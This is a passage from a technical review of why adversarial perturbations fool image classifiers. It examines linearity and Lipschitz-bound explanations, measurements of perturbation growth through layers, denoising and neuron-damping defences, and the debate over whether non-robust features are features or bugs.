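Suppose a unit reads all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and $m$ is 0.01, a figure invented for illustration. Changes of 8/255 whose signs match those of the weights shift the unit's total by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs are random and the weights are of similar size, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. The matched perturbation is therefore $\sqrt{n}\approx 55$ times as effective as the random one, although both change each value by the same amount. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor would be about 388.

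Whether this carries over to a deep network depends on how close to linear the network is. Goodfellow and colleagues think most networks are close enough, because designers favour nearly linear units, which are easier to train. When they changed an image of a handwritten digit by increasing amounts in the FGSM direction, the graphs of the logits consisted of a few straight segments, and the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

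*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more strictly. A network built from piecewise-linear units divides the space of images into regions and computes a single linear function in each. If the linear explanation were exactly right, a clean image and its FGSM version would share a region. They didn't, and the network's function bent more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. That seems right for exact linearity, but a line with many slight bends can still be fairly straight overall, which is enough for small changes to add up as the explanation describes.

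This argument does not require a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, that told 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) measured the average distortion needed to make a classifier get every digit wrong. A linear classifier needed a root-mean-square change of 0.062 per pixel, and two networks with two hidden layers needed 0.058 and 0.065, so the extra layers made almost no difference. If depth matters, it must be because the layers multiply one another's effects.

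### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues supplied that argument too. The Lipschitz constant $L_k$ of layer $k$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Since each layer receives what the previous one has already stretched, the factors multiply:

$$\|\Delta h^{(K)}\|\le L_1L_2\cdots L_K\,\|\delta\| .$$

If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$ and then replaces negative numbers with zero, $L_k$ is at most the largest singular value of $W_k$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases the distance between two vectors, and neither does max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch.

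They computed the bounds for AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the last three layers. Their product, which bounds the whole network, is about 793,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, and proposes training that constrains each layer for that reason.

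The same calculation works for other norms. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the $L_\infty$ version, in which a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit. For the unit above, that sum is 0.01 × 3,072 = 30.7, and multiplying it by 8/255 gives 0.96 again. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation is therefore the Lipschitz argument applied to a single layer.

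The product is only an upper bound, however, and it is usually far above the true value. Suppose one layer doubles a vector's first coordinate and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their actual constant is 1. A network reaches the bound only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. The zeroing steps widen the gap further. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) shows that the estimate may become too large by a further factor at each of these steps, which can make it "very large and unrealistic".

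Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance, but a large bound doesn't show that one exists. Some later papers are less careful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) derives the bound for one layer and concludes that a layer amplifies the perturbation whenever its largest singular value exceeds 1, although the inequality only permits amplification. *DeepDefense* (2025) likewise treats progressive amplification as a consequence of the product.

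The product of the weights' norms can also underestimate a network's sensitivity. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to its size across a batch of images. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the usual product bound for networks of linear or convolutional layers with non-stretching activation functions, so the bound doesn't account for batch normalisation. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that with batch normalisation, sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix stretches anything. In their construction, one input has no component in a certain direction and a nearly identical input has a small one, which repeated rescaling brings up to full size.

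They predicted from this that noise which adds new directions to an image should do more harm than equally strong noise within the directions the image already has, and their experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 supported this. In one example, strong noise within the existing directions made a 5 look rather like an 8 to a person, but the network still read it correctly, while faint pixel noise fooled it. The theorem describes a worst case with specially chosen weights. It also assumes that the network rescales using the current batch, whereas networks in use mostly rely on averages stored during training.

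### Growth measured inside networks

Bounds can't settle whether perturbations actually grow, so Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured it. For each layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, they divided the size of the change by the size of the clean activations:

$$E_l=\frac{\|h^{(l)}(x+\delta)-h^{(l)}(x)\|_1}{\|h^{(l)}(x)\|_1}.$$

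Averaged over 30 attacked images, this ratio rose through the layers and ended far above the ratio for images with random noise. They called this rise the error amplification effect. The random-noise curve is an important control because the ratio can also rise when the clean activations shrink.

They discovered the effect after a defence failed. They had trained small networks, called denoisers, to clean images before classification. Some learned to move the pixels back towards the clean image, while another learned to restore the classifier's logits to their clean values, regardless of how that changed the pixels. The table gives results for attacks with a limit of 16/255.

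| Denoiser | Average pixel distance from the clean image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Simple autoencoder, trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net, trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| U-net, trained on logits | Larger than with no denoiser | 69.2% |

The U-net trained on pixels removed more than 60% of the pixel distance, but this did not help the classifier. By the top layer, the remaining perturbation had grown almost as large as it would have been without denoising. Liao and colleagues see this as proof that the network strongly amplifies small remainders. The last row doesn't fit this explanation well, because that denoiser made the perturbation at the input larger, yet the classifier mostly recovered. They suggest that this denoiser adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

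The 69.2% was measured against attacks that ignored the denoiser, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The method won a 2017 competition against 106 other teams. Xie and colleagues later tested the winning entry with the five best attacks from the same competition, at a limit of 32, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks.

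Robust networks seem to let perturbations grow less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, averaged the absolute change in each channel between clean and attacked images, and found that adversarial training lowers it. Their measure doesn't divide by the size of the clean activations, so rescaling the activations can affect it. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that networks readily change scale. When they perturbed hidden layers during training, the networks made their activations very large, which left the perturbations relatively small.

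Counts of active features give more mixed evidence that errors grow from layer to layer. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD raised the number of active features in ResNet18 by 10 to 30% in the early layers and by 180% in the last block. They attribute this growth to interference building up with depth. With FGSM, the increase shrank from 30% in the first layer to 2% in the last block.

### Removing noise from the features

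If growth inside the network causes the error, a filter inside the network should help. Xie and colleagues began by plotting the activations of single channels in the middle of a ResNet-50. For a photograph of a digital clock, one channel was active mainly on the clock. After an attack that made the network classify the photograph as a space heater, the same channel was active all over the image.

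They added four denoising blocks to a larger network, ResNet-152. At each position, the best version of the block takes a weighted average of the activations at all positions, giving similar positions more weight. It then passes the average through a small convolution and adds the result to the original activations so that useful detail isn't lost. They trained the network adversarially with the blocks in place and tested it with PGD attacks whose gradients passed through the blocks.

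| Network (adversarially trained, limit 16) | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Most of the gain reported in the abstract, from an earlier record of 27.9% to 55.7%, came from better adversarial training. The blocks themselves account for 3.2 points. This small gain is fairly credible because blocks of the same form without the filter did worse, so extra weights alone don't explain it. But filtering didn't help by itself. When Xie and colleagues removed the small convolution, accuracy under 10 steps fell to 52.1%, slightly below the network without blocks.

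It is also unclear whether the blocks work by reducing noise. The pictures suggest that they do, but Xie and colleagues concede that they couldn't compare noise levels between networks, because adding a block changes the size of all the features. *First line of defense* (2024) puts a noise filter in the first layer instead, and shows feature maps of attacked images that look much like the clean ones. This evidence is also visual, so it has the same weakness as the heat maps that Kotyan and Vargas judged by eye.

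### Damping the early layers of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and lets the vectors exchange information at every layer. An additional vector, the class token, gathers the information the network needs for its answer. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed attacks through a vision transformer with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. They made 500 attacked ImageNet images by adding perturbations that pushed each image's class token towards that of another image.

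The class tokens of clean and attacked images stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8, and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11. Islam and colleagues also scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient and listed the highest-scoring 0.1 to 2% for each image. They called a neuron adversarial if it was on the attacked image's list but not the clean image's. There were few such neurons in layers 0 to 2. With lists of 1% or more, they reached 30 to 40% in the middle layers, and with lists of 2% they peaked at 60 to 70% before dropping sharply at the end. A list of the top 2% can't contain 60% of a layer's neurons, so these percentages must either come from pooling the lists of many patches or be the share of each attacked image's list that is absent from the clean image's list.

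The curve is less informative than it looks, because the attack determines both of its ends. The perturbation has to be small at the input, and the search stops once the final representation closely matches the target's, so similarity to the clean image has to start high and finish low. The only finding is how similarity changes between those two points, and that is a correlation.

Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, provides better evidence because it intervenes on the network. It uses pairs of clean and attacked images to find the adversarial neurons, then multiplies those neurons' activations by a small number (0.1 in the main tests) whenever the network runs. The network needs no retraining. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for the twelve-layer network (ViT-B) and a smaller one (ViT-S).

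| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Class-token attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 88.0% | 68.0% | 20.2% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B, damped | 85.7% | 72.3% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| ViT-S | 81.5% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-S, damped | 71.0% | 53.2% | 40.7% | 33.0% | 24.0% |

Damping neurons in layer 0 alone gave most of the benefit. When Islam and colleagues started from the output end instead, accuracy stayed near zero until the damping reached back to about layer 3. The growth view predicts this, since an error should be easiest to stop before it has spread. The damping also worked on new classes. Damping neurons chosen on a ten-class dataset raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 60.0% under a 100-step PGD attack.

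The layer-0 result may have another explanation. Islam and colleagues report no adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. If they computed the perturbations for the undamped network, almost any change to its first layer might spoil them, because all later layers depend on it. The ViT-B results fit this explanation: 100 steps did slightly less harm than 20, as one might expect if the extra steps only fitted the perturbation more closely to the undamped network. Damping the same number of randomly chosen neurons in layer 0 would help to separate the two explanations. The comparison with adversarial training, which reached 27.5% under 100 PGD steps, also means little, since the training used only the small set of images used to choose the neurons.

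### Size or direction

Random noise of the same size does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation, and a view based on size has to explain why. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) tested four ImageNet classifiers that were right on 81.8% of clean images, on average. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.02 at every pixel value left their decisions unaffected. When the signs of these changes came instead from an average of attacks on 270 other networks, accuracy fell to 13.2%. The two perturbations are equally large in every norm. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of digits until a person could hardly read them. A network still got 51% right, though an adversarial perturbation about a sixteenth as strong fooled it every time.

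Defenders of this view can reply that layers stretch some directions and shrink others, and that an attack searches for a direction that the layers together stretch. Liao and colleagues' two curves fit this well. But the reply changes the view substantially. Defenders now need to explain why training leaves such directions in the network and why they lead to wrong answers, and a curve of growing distances doesn't help with either question.

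*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a different reply, arguing that resistance to noise and weakness to attack are connected. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image with 3,072 values, and that random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value causes an error 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it, so the boundary must lie $2.33\sigma$ from the image. The full noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{3072}\,\sigma$, or $55\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore about 1/24 as far from the image as a typical noisy copy, even though 99% of those copies are classified correctly. The paper also reports that several defences that only hid their gradients from attackers did not improve robustness to random noise either.

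This explains the contrast between random and chosen perturbations, but with the same $\sqrt{n}$ as in Goodfellow and colleagues' sum. The explanation would hold for a network of any depth, so it supports the view that the effect comes from a single sum and is not evidence that errors grow from layer to layer.

Perturbations that are not attacks can also grow. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small, undirected perturbations of a single token through a language model. They grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle, and shrank again towards the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size. Language models differ from image classifiers, but the result suggests that early growth is part of normal operation. If so, growth could count as evidence about attacks only when it exceeds that of a harmless perturbation, as it did in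 Liao and colleagues' measurements.

### Growth towards what?

Vargas and Su's one-pixel experiments had already shown that a disturbance can spread through the last layer without changing the label. The size of a change doesn't determine which class it favours. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) gives an example from medical imaging, where an unnoticeable change to one image could make its representation match that of a different image. The attacker chooses which image to match, so a full account has to explain how the perturbation moves the activations towards that image's representation, as well as how far it moves them.

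Islam and colleagues come closest to tracking this, because they also compared each attacked image with its target. Similarity to the target rose in layers 9 to 11, well after the attacked image's class token had begun to diverge from the clean image's. In the middle layers, then, the token already differed from the clean image's but did not yet closely resemble the target's.

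## The view that the perturbation adds features of another class

Perhaps the perturbation moves the activations towards another class because it supplies evidence for that class. On this view, the attacked image of a lemon contains a pattern associated with tennis balls. The pattern is too faint for a person to notice, but it is a good clue in ordinary photographs, so the network is responding correctly to its input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known version of this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They point out that training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people would use it.

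The growth view doesn't explain why training leaves sensitive directions in a network. The view that the perturbation adds features of another class would explain this, because it holds that the directions are useful.

### Robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. The activations of a network's last hidden layer are the features it uses to decide. Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $f$ is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

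$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0 .$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done the worst possible within the size limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with $\gamma=0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the true class negative.

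An invented example shows why an accurate classifier would use such a feature. Suppose it has two independent measurements of each image, both following a bell curve. One describes the object's shape and averages +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. The other describes a faint texture and averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker can change each measurement by up to 8/255.

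| | Shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if used alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[yf(x)]$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.68 | −0.51 |

Texture is the better clue, although it differs only slightly between the classes. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 200 for texture. A typical image of the first class then scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering both measurements by 8/255 barely changes the shape, but it reduces the score to about −1.3 and so changes the label.

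Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general model of this kind, in which the data come from two bell-shaped distributions. They prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A step that is tiny in the attacker's norm can be large relative to how much the data vary in that direction, and the classifier's output depends on this relative size.

Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on the texture, because it computes the loss on inputs the attacker has already changed. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports that, in experiments on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, networks learn mostly non-robust features under standard training, while adversarial training suppresses those features and strengthens the robust ones.

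### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The main evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. They chose a target class for every training image and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network output that class. Each perturbation had an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, less than a third of the change made by turning one black pixel white. Each altered image received the label of its target class, so a picture that looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

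If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing about real deer. The table gives the second network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
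| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. In that version the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer was labelled "dog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call a clean test picture of a deer a dog. To label it correctly, the network had to use what the perturbation had added to the cats. It could have fitted the training labels perfectly from visible shapes, yet it often relied on the faint patterns.

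The result seems reliable. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

The view also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar data should learn similar predictive patterns, so a perturbation that adds such a pattern should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples.

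In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same last-layer activations for both. They labelled the result with the training image's class. A new network, trained on these altered images without any attacks, classified 48.2% of test images correctly under an $L_2$ attack of size 0.25 and 21.9% at size 0.5. An ordinary network scored 4.5% and 0%.

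So the data do affect robustness, but training on the cleaned data gave far less of it than adversarial training, which reached 82.5% and 70.9%. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test with $L_\infty$ attacks, the network trained on cleaned data scored 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, against 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They think the network trained on cleaned data still found non-robust features in the images, because images rebuilt from its last hidden layer looked like those rebuilt from an ordinary network. If they are right, nobody has yet completely removed the supposed cause, so this test of the view is weaker than it first appears.

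### Did ordinary clues leak in?

The second network might have learned from small changes to robust features rather than from non-robust features. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. If the target labels are chosen at random, they are unrelated to the feature before the attack. After the attack, images labelled "cat" have slightly higher values on average than images labelled "dog", and a network could learn from that difference.

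Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the possible effect of this leakage. He took ten linear features, whose robustness he could calculate, from a robust linear classifier. He then trained a new linear classifier on the random-target data using only those features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Goh instead compares 23.5% with 88%, the Restricted ImageNet result, so leakage could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because robust features that aren't linear might leak more.

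On the fixed-target data, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Leakage can't help much here, because an attack that moves the feature from −1 to −0.9 still leaves it pointing to the original class, and each original class always gets the same wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had built the fixed-target version partly for this reason, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of its accuracy. This seems right, which makes the 43.7% on the fixed-target data better evidence for the view than the higher 63.3%.

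The fixed-target result also helps with a flaw in the definition. A feature could count as useful and non-robust because it is the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part. If the attacked features were like this, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label. It would then do badly on the clean test set, but it did fairly well.

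Eric Wallace suggested instead that the second network might simply be copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the images can't just be passing on the first network's weights. They accepted that the second network copies features from the first, but argued that these features must be useful, because otherwise the second network couldn't learn to classify new photographs from them.

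### Splitting the change into components

All of this evidence comes from training data and test scores. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) looked inside the networks. They took 50 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes, such as taxi, zebra and banana, and altered each photograph to try to make a network classify it as each of the other seven classes in turn. They used three gradient-based attacks on five convolutional networks, which produced 42,000 attacked images.

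Mikriukov and colleagues first compared the activations of each attacked image with those of its clean original. The cosine similarity fell with depth in all five networks, coming close to 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet under PGD. This also fits the growth view, though they did not run the comparison with random noise that made Liao and colleagues' measurements so useful.

Next they asked what the change $\Delta h$ consists of, using matrix factorisation. The method starts from a large table $A$ with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. It looks for a short list of directions, the rows of a matrix $M$, so that every row of $A$ is approximately a weighted sum of them:

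$$A\approx WM,\qquad\text{with } W \text{ and } M \text{ chosen to minimise } \|A-WM\| .$$

With three channels, for example, the list might contain two directions, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The row (2, 4, 0) is then twice the first direction, and the row (1, 3, 3) is the sum of both.

Mikriukov and colleagues used two versions of the method. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average and picks the directions in which the rows vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $W$ or $M$, so components can only add to each other, which often makes them easier to interpret.

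PCA showed that the change is concentrated in some directions, but not in very few. In the last block of ResNet50, which has 2,048 channels, 2.7% of the components (about 55) held half of the variance that PGD produced, and 23.7% (about 485) held 90%. In ResNet18, with 512 channels, the figures were 11.5% and 58.3%. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a few meaningful directions make up the perturbation, but "a few" understates the number, since it takes several hundred to hold 90% of the variance. They give no comparable figures for clean activations or harmless noise, which may be similarly concentrated.

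Their intervention is more convincing. They used NMF to extract three components from $\Delta h$, and then added one at a time to the activations of the clean image. If $m$ is a component scaled to length 1, the later layers received

$$h(x)+\gamma\,(\Delta h\cdot m)\,m ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much of the component is added. One or two of the three components were usually enough to raise the target's probability and lower the true class's, though more slowly than the whole change did. The remaining one tended to raise the true class. That may be a side effect of NMF, because Mikriukov and colleagues had to replace every fall in activation with zero before they could use it. The components therefore leave out any channel that the attack switched off. In the lemon example, they would include the rise in fuzz but miss a fall in citrus rind.

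The components also depended on the target class. Attacks that made ResNet50 output "taxi" gave 63 directions, three components for each combination of seven starting classes and three attack methods. These included two groups of about twenty similar directions, and each group contained directions from attacks on vehicles, animals and fruit.

Any successful attack has to raise the score for "taxi", so the attacks' effects will tend to line up in a layer this close to the output, even if nothing about them resembles a real taxi. Their alignment therefore doesn't show that the attacks add features of a taxi. A better test would compare these directions with the activations of ordinary taxi photographs, ideally in earlier layers too.

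### Shapes in an averaged perturbation

A single perturbation usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that it contains recognisable shapes that are hard to see because they are noisy and incomplete. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten slightly noisy copies and generated a perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks. They averaged each photograph's 2,700 perturbations, which mostly cancels the noise that differs between networks and keeps what the perturbations share.

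The averaged perturbation often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a frog. When volunteers matched each averaged perturbation to one of 20 classes, they chose the photograph's own class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A VGG-16 network that was not used to make the averages identified that class 56.0% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time for perturbations made on a single network.

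The shapes contribute to the attack's effect. When Menn and colleagues applied the averaged perturbation only inside the object's outline, the average accuracy of four test networks fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%. When they applied it only to the background, which covered a slightly larger area, accuracy was between 60.6% and 69.0%.

However, these attacks had no target, and the shapes belonged to the true class. The shapes were inverted, roughly like a photographic negative, so adding them to the photograph weakened the object's own features. Menn and colleagues call this masking. Masking fits the part of the view about useful features, but it removes evidence for the true class (suppression, in Xu and colleagues' terms) instead of adding evidence for another class (promotion).

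Features of another class did appear in targeted attacks. An attack from Siamese cat to tiger made the fur more orange and the stripes stronger, and one from hen to cock gave the bird a larger, redder crest. These effects were fainter, and Menn and colleagues chose pairs of similar classes to make them visible. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so different networks produce different changes, which cancel out when averaged.

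Averaging keeps the parts of the perturbations that many networks share and discards the rest, even if the discarded part does most of the damage in one network. The shared part does damage too, since the averaged perturbations lowered the four networks' accuracy far more than perturbations of the same size made on a single ResNet-50, which left accuracy at 63.3%. The averages therefore explain transfer between networks better than they explain an attack on one network.

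Menn and colleagues also suggest that recognisable features explain part of the relabelling result, because the perturbed images contain faint but correct shapes of the target class. If people can recognise those shapes because they are robust features, the suggestion is another version of Goh's objection, and the fixed-target data are evidence against it. But the shapes may not be robust, since a small perturbation may easily reverse a pattern that people can recognise after averaging and amplification.

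### Bird detectors that respond to other things

If perturbations add real features, a unit that detects bird heads should respond when an attack adds something bird-like. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) found units that responded this way, but concluded that such units do not really detect things like bird heads.

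Dong and colleagues attacked each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images towards ten classes to which the networks gave very low probability, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. For each unit, they collected the 1% of clean images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most. In VGG-16, the top clean images for unit 147 showed bird heads. The top attacked images showed objects with nothing obvious in common, while attacked images of real birds did not strongly activate the unit. They conclude that such units detect only patches that help to tell the classes apart, rather than truly detecting objects.

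Most of the objects that activated unit 147 came from images that the attack had made the network classify as birds. More generally, the more specific a unit's preferred classes were on clean images, the more often the attacked images that activated it most had those classes as targets, and the less often they showed objects from those classes. A supporter of the feature view would expect this, because on that view unit 147 responds to some pattern that accompanies bird heads in ordinary photographs, and the attack adds the pattern without the bird.

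The two interpretations differ on whether real birds carry the pattern. If they do, unit 147 is responding to a genuine clue that people don't use; otherwise, the attack has found an input that activates the unit without being evidence of a bird. Dong and colleagues' pictures don't show which interpretation is correct. Attacking three networks at once also favours perturbations that work on several networks, so their images may contain more shared features than an attack on a single network would produce.

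Their measurements of whole layers show that the attacks moved images only part of the way to the target class. In the last convolutional layer, attacked images were 0.73 to 0.80 times as far from photographs of the target class as images of the original class normally are, depending on the network. But their activations weren't typical of the target class. Dong and colleagues modelled the usual activations of each class and flagged images that fitted their predicted class poorly. In ResNet-18, a randomly chosen attacked image fitted its predicted class worse than a randomly chosen clean image about 93% of the time.

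This rules out the simplest version of the view, in which the lemon's activations become those of an ordinary tennis ball. It does not rule out a version in which fragile evidence for a tennis ball outweighs the robust evidence for a lemon, because that combination would also be unusual.

### Bugs or features?

The debate often contrasts "features" with "bugs", meaning errors in a particular trained network that correspond to nothing useful in the data. The two can exist together, and Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not make networks robust as long as useful, non-robust features remain.

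Some of the usual evidence is compatible with either view. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 90.8%. This drop is expected if training stops the network from using some useful features, but almost any extra restriction on training can lower accuracy. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is ambiguous too, because networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, transfer depended on how similarly the networks' feature directions were arranged.

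The relabelling experiment is much harder to explain with bugs alone. A quirk that exists only in the first network teaches the second one nothing about clean photographs. Preetum Nakkiran did build perturbations of this sort, which don't transfer and teach a new network almost nothing, but he had to add a special term to the attack to get them.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack on the original network, they measured how much the attack changed this average, relative to how much the average typically differs between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the average hardly changed, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means it changed as much as if a typical image from the other class had replaced the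 original.

| PGD limit | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Almost every attack at the usual limit of 8/255 also affected the other networks, but most successful attacks at 1/255 barely affected them. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that works may therefore exploit something quite different from one who does as much damage as possible within a large limit.

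The low scores are more informative than the high ones. If a perturbation has no effect on four similar networks, it probably contains little that is useful in the data. If it affects all four, they may share either a useful feature or a mistake.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that the patterns help a network trained with labels but doubt that they should be called features. They built CIFAR-10 images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them with four methods. Three of the methods use no labels; one, for example, trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. To measure how much each network had learned, they put a simple classifier on top and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on natural images. In the worst case across the four methods, robust features kept 0.791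 of the usual accuracy and non-robust features only 0.307. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts.

But their non-robust images look almost the same as the unrelated photographs they started from. A method that ignores labels is more likely to pick out the large, clear object in a picture than a faint pattern. That object has nothing to do with the assigned label, so low accuracy is unsurprising even if the pattern is a genuine clue. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence in their finding that adversarial examples transferred well between different designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Which patterns a network uses evidently depends on how it was trained as well as on the data.

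The evidence favours the feature view for ordinary attacks at the usual limits, mainly because of the fixed-target experiment. Bugs seem to matter more for the smallest perturbations. We can't tell from the relabelling results how much of any single attack comes from features and how much from bugs, because a new network can learn from thousands of images even if only part of each perturbation is useful.

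### Back to the lemon

This view most clearly answers the last of the four questions about the attacked lemon. It holds that training left the network sensitive to a faint texture because the texture was useful. It also suggests that the change in activations represents evidence for a tennis ball, but it describes that evidence only by what it predicts. An investigator could not learn from the relabelling experiment that the pattern is fuzz, or even that it is a single pattern.

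The view does not predict which layers' activations will change, because a non-robust feature is a function of the image, and the network might compute it in an early layer or build it up gradually over many layers.

Experiments have only partly established what causes the error. Ilyas and colleagues intervened on the training data and showed that perturbations contain something a network can learn from. This does not establish that channel 40 made this network err. Mikriukov and colleagues intervened on activations and found that some directions can produce the error, but they did not show that those directions correspond to useful patterns in the data.

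An investigator could use relabelling to test whether a channel raised by an attack carries a useful feature. Suppose a PGD attack on a large set of lemon photographs raises channel 40, and a new network trained on the perturbed photographs, labelled "tennis ball", learns to recognise real tennis balls. The investigator would then repeat the attack with a penalty that keeps channel 40 at its clean values. If the new perturbations still fool the original network, but a second network trained on them no longer learns to recognise tennis balls, channel 40 was carrying the useful feature.

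## The view that overlapping features interfere

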